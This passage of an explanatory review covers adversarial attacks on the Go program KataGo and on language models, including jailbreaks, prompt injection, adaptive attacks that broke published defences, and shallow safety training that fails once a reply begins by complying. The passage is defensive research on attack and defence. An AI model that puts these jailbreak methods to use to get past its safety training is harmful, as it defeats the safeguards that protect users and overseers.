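The protection did not last once the attacker could train again. After further training against a KataGo network from May 2023, the attacker's win rate rose back to 47% at 4,096 visits. By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much adversarial training, but a new attacker trained by Tseng and colleagues won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from that attack to the training data. Another attacker then won 56% of its games against the network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues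 report that fine-tuning a successful cyclic attacker took only 8% of the computation used for the defence.

They next tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, starting from a 2022 network that had no adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. This is close to the min-max procedure for images, except that the attacker stays the same while KataGo trains.

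After each round, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers when given at least 16 visits. But the last attacker in the series won 42% of its games against the final network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate networks, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it attacked. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repeated rounds gave some protection.

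The remaining defence was a different architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A newly trained attacker still beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

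The table collects the win rates. The figure of 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the transformer's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | The same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
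| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last cyclic attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| The same network | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

An attacker that trains longer might win more often, so these figures are lower bounds on how often each defended program can lose. They are hard to compare with robust accuracy on images because the Go attackers differ in how long they trained and where they started.

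### What the failures share

All but one of the successful attacks in the table exploit cyclic groups. They differ in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one variant carried over poorly to the next. Similarly, the networks that learned to ignore coloured polygons over a photograph did worse when the colours changed.

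KataGo's developer gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' short online summary. Cyclic groups, like ordinary fights, vary in an enormous number of ways, such as whether the group is racing another to avoid capture and how many free points each has. But cyclic groups are much rarer in self-play than ordinary fights, so the network learns them badly and has many separate weaknesses. An attacker needs to find only one and has no reason to look for the rest.

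On this account, the training data are plentiful but lack variety. KataGo's public training run, which began in 2020, has produced more than 106 million games. The same facts also fit the view that poor features are the cause. Tseng and colleagues observe that the networks fail to represent a shape that amateurs learn easily, even after adversarial training on many examples in which that shape decides the game.

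The exception in the table, the "gift" attack, has a different cause. Go's superko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then has to capture one back. Superko forbids that capture, so an effectively dead group of the attacker's stones survives.

KataGo's network receives information about which moves superko forbids, but its predictions in these positions stayed the same when the developer changed the version of the rule. The developer notes that the version makes no difference in over 99.9% of positions, and that this shape often occurs harmlessly in ordinary games. The network has probably learned to ignore superko because it almost never matters, much as image classifiers learn shortcuts.

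Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spots never exploits them. A later experiment suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human amateurs. One was convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both played an existing cyclic attacker from 24 set openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games for each. The attacker succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so this result fits the developer's explanation better than one that depends on self-play.

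The mixed network was also the stronger player. The version of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that Ju, Wu and colleagues published in 2025 reports that it won 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. But the attacker had not trained against either network, and KataGo's hand-written positions had looked like a complete success in the same kind of test. The experiment is so far weak evidence of robustness, though it is good evidence that architecture affects how well a network judges rings.

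The question now matters in practice because KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was weaker than a convolutional network with the same search, so their result may not carry over to the new networks. A fair test would require training new attackers against them.

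Another experiment could test the developer's explanation directly. Researchers could generate ring positions at random, train networks on increasingly varied sets of the same size, and hold back some kinds of ring for testing. If a lack of variety is the cause, networks trained on more varied sets should do better on the kinds they have never seen.

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any fixed attack took little computation. The bottleneck is producing the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds of training. The researchers also suggest training a population of different players, so that each faces opponents that play differently.

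### How the threat model changes for text

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes for a user, such as a web page.

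These attackers can write whatever they like, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to an image. Researchers can instead limit the attacker's computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) takes this approach and measures how the risk of a harmful reply grows with that computation.

There is no agreed correct answer either. A refusal can take any form, and a reply may be partly harmful, useless or wrong, so someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success. It also found that one family of attacks had some success against every model and that model size did not predict robustness.

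*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of this difficulty by turning language models into classifiers. The six tasks included recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and checking whether two passwords match. The attacks add a short string of text to the input. For two tasks the string cannot change the correct answer, and for the others the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

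They count an attack as successful only if the model was right before the attack and wrong after it. Without this condition, a weak model would look vulnerable to attacks just because it makes many mistakes. In their one test with free-text replies, for instance, the smallest model refused 55.6% of harmful requests before any attack, while the largest refused 98.1%.

### Adversarial training on prompts

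Howe and colleagues studied two families of models, Pythia, which ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Without adversarial training, being larger helped models on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* also finds that how much size helps depends on the kind of attack.

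Training on much more text did not remove the vulnerability. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as the Pythia models, and attacks on both families succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation. The two families differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra text.

The adversarial training went as follows:

1. The program attacks 200 training examples, using the current model.
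2. It adds the altered examples to a pool that also holds those from earlier rounds.
3. It draws 1,000 examples from the pool and from the unaltered data, and trains the model on them.
4. It repeats the cycle with the updated model.

After five rounds, the attack's success rate had dropped from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers usually lose accuracy on unaltered images. One possible reason is that the added strings carry no information about the correct answer, so the model loses little accuracy by ignoring them.

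Howe and colleagues then changed the attack.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong search, text added at the end | Longer search of the same kind | Protection held at all sizes |
| Strong search, text added at the end | Weaker search of another kind, also at the end | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| Random text at the end | Strong search, also at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, with little gain for large ones |
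| Strong search, text added at the end | Strong search, text inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones much less |
| Strong search, text added at the end | Strong search, text added at the start | No model size was reliably protected |

As with images, protection held when the attacker searched harder but weakened when the kind of change was new. Moving the string to the start doesn't change the task, and a reader who had learned to ignore irrelevant text would hardly notice. These models had learned a narrower defence that depended on where the text appeared. Larger models generalised further, but their generalisation was also limited. The test with text at the start used one training run per model because it took so much compute, though other tasks gave similar results.

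### Whether attack or defence gains more from computation

Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs per input to succeed on 2% of inputs. Plotted on logarithmic scales for a given model, Howe and colleagues' results lie close to a straight line, which means that

A ≈ k · Dˢ

Here k and s are constants for that model, and s was below 1 for every model studied. If s were 0.5, for example, four times as much adversarial training would only double the computation an attack needs. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computation. The value of s was even lower when the attack used in testing differed from the one used in training.

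With the same amount of compute used for defence, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as conditional, and it extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and one method of training.

The slope also doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more computation in absolute terms. On the spam task, an attack that used one millionth of a model's pretraining computation per message succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defence therefore used as much computation as attacking ten messages. That is little computation for the effect, but this may not matter to an attacker who needs only one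 success. In Go, by contrast, an attacker trains once and can then use the same strategy in many games.

### Training on internal activations

Searching for harmful text is slow because words are discrete, and a program cannot move a word slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Latent adversarial training moves the attack inside the network, where the activations are ordinary numbers. If f is the first part of the network and g the rest, the objective becomes

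min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

This is the min-max formula with the change δ applied to the activations f(x) instead of the input. δ can again be limited to a small budget, and PGD can search within it. Howe and colleagues say that such methods find adversarial examples with less computation than their own search over text, and could shift the balance towards the defender. Tseng and colleagues also propose them for Go, to avoid the computation needed to train attackers.

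The method's weakness is the choice of ε. Some changes to the activations don't correspond to any possible text, so training against them may waste effort or harm ordinary performance. Some texts may also move the activations by more than ε.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) intervenes inside the network in another way. It selects some of a language model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different places in a text, and strengthens or weakens them. Its developers trained separate versions on different kinds of harmful examples:

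| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Excessive refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Jailbreaks found by automated search only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |

The last two columns come from different tests. The version trained on plain harmful requests had seen no jailbreaks, yet it did almost as well as the version trained on all three kinds. This is the right sort of test for unseen attacks, and the result is encouraging. But the developers ran it themselves, and the figures do not show how the defence would do against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. That matters a great deal for language models, because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*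 (2025) that adaptive attacks broke twelve recently published defences, most with success rates above 90%.

### Filtering and rewriting the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models safer by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

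This is resistance to fine-tuning, in which an attacker changes the model's weights. It matters for models whose weights anyone can download, but it differs from resistance to hostile inputs, which don't change the weights. Filtering does limit what a hostile prompt can achieve on the filtered subject, because the model never learned the removed material. But it doesn't train the model to handle misleading prompts better. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

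Ilyas and colleagues built their robust dataset to make an image classifier harder to fool. *Deep Ignorance* filters out the knowledge an attacker wants, which doesn't settle whether the model is easy to fool. Because the two kinds of filtering have different goals, success with one is little evidence that the other works.

Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, come closer to changing how a model responds to harmful prompts. They filtered the pretraining text, rewrote some unsafe passages to be safer, added examples of refusals and marked harmful text with a special label. The attack success rate on standard safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks.

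That is a large improvement for a change made mostly to the data. However, the combination includes examples of the desired behaviour, so the gain does not show that cleaner text alone makes a model safer. The benchmarks also use fixed prompts, and KataGo's results against its original attacker show how little a fixed test can reveal. To separate the effects, researchers could train one model on filtered text alone, one with added refusals alone and one with both, then test each against the same adaptive attack.

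### Safety training that acts on the first few words

The view that models rely on the wrong features has a close parallel in safety training. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this training mainly changes how a reply begins. A language model chooses each token in the light of those before it, so the probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is

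P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Once a language model begins a refusal, it is likely to finish it. Training can therefore reach a low loss by making the opening of a refusal very likely, which changes only the probabilities of the first few tokens. The probabilities of later tokens, which determine how the model would continue a reply that had started badly, can stay mostly unchanged.

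Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to each token of harmful replies before and after safety training, and found that they differed most over the first few tokens. They also found that a model without safety training behaved almost as safely as a safety-trained one when its reply began with a standard refusal phrase.

To fix this, they added training examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. This spread the effect of safety training over more of the reply and made the models more resistant to several known attacks. The result is fairly good evidence for the diagnosis, because the added examples directly target the supposed shortcut. But it doesn't show that shallow training is the only cause. Attacks also work on Howe and colleagues' classifiers, which give a single answer with no opening words to rely on.

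The failure also resembles KataGo's trouble with superko. Nearly every refusal in ordinary training begins like a refusal, so the model has little need to learn what to do when the opening doesn't fit the right response. Adding the missing cases helps, as it did in Go, but the Go results suggest that this may fix only the cases someone thought to add.

### Reasoning time as a rival remedy

The remedies so far change the model before anyone uses it. A developer can also let the model do more work on each input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's reasoning models could think. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. More thinking lowered the success rate of many attacks, often to nearly zero, without adversarial training for the purpose. It did not always help, including in some cases where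 it was unclear what the model's rules required.

Additional thinking might help because it lets a model check a first impression that an attacker has distorted. This works only if the later steps can detect the mistake, and they may repeat it if they rely on the same faulty judgement.

The same remedy has a longer record in Go, where search is a form of thinking before each move. Raising the search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut one cyclic attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%. Raising it from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the win rate of the separately trained attacker in the nine-round experiment from 81% to 4%. The developer reports that search corrects the "gift" mistake more easily than the cyclic ones, because the trouble appears within two or three moves. The capture of a cyclic group may be many moves ahead, and until the search reaches it, the search depends on the network's mistaken evaluation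 of the ring.

With new training, attackers overcame a good deal of extra search, winning 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The defender also has to run the extra search on every move, while the attacker only has to train once. Reasoning time in language models has the same drawback, since it also slows down harmless requests.

A useful comparison would give adversarial training and longer reasoning the same total computation over a model's expected use, and let attackers adapt to each. Measuring how much computation attackers need at several levels of defence would then show which remedy has the steeper slope in Howe and colleagues' sense, meaning that the attacker's computation rises faster as the defender's increases.
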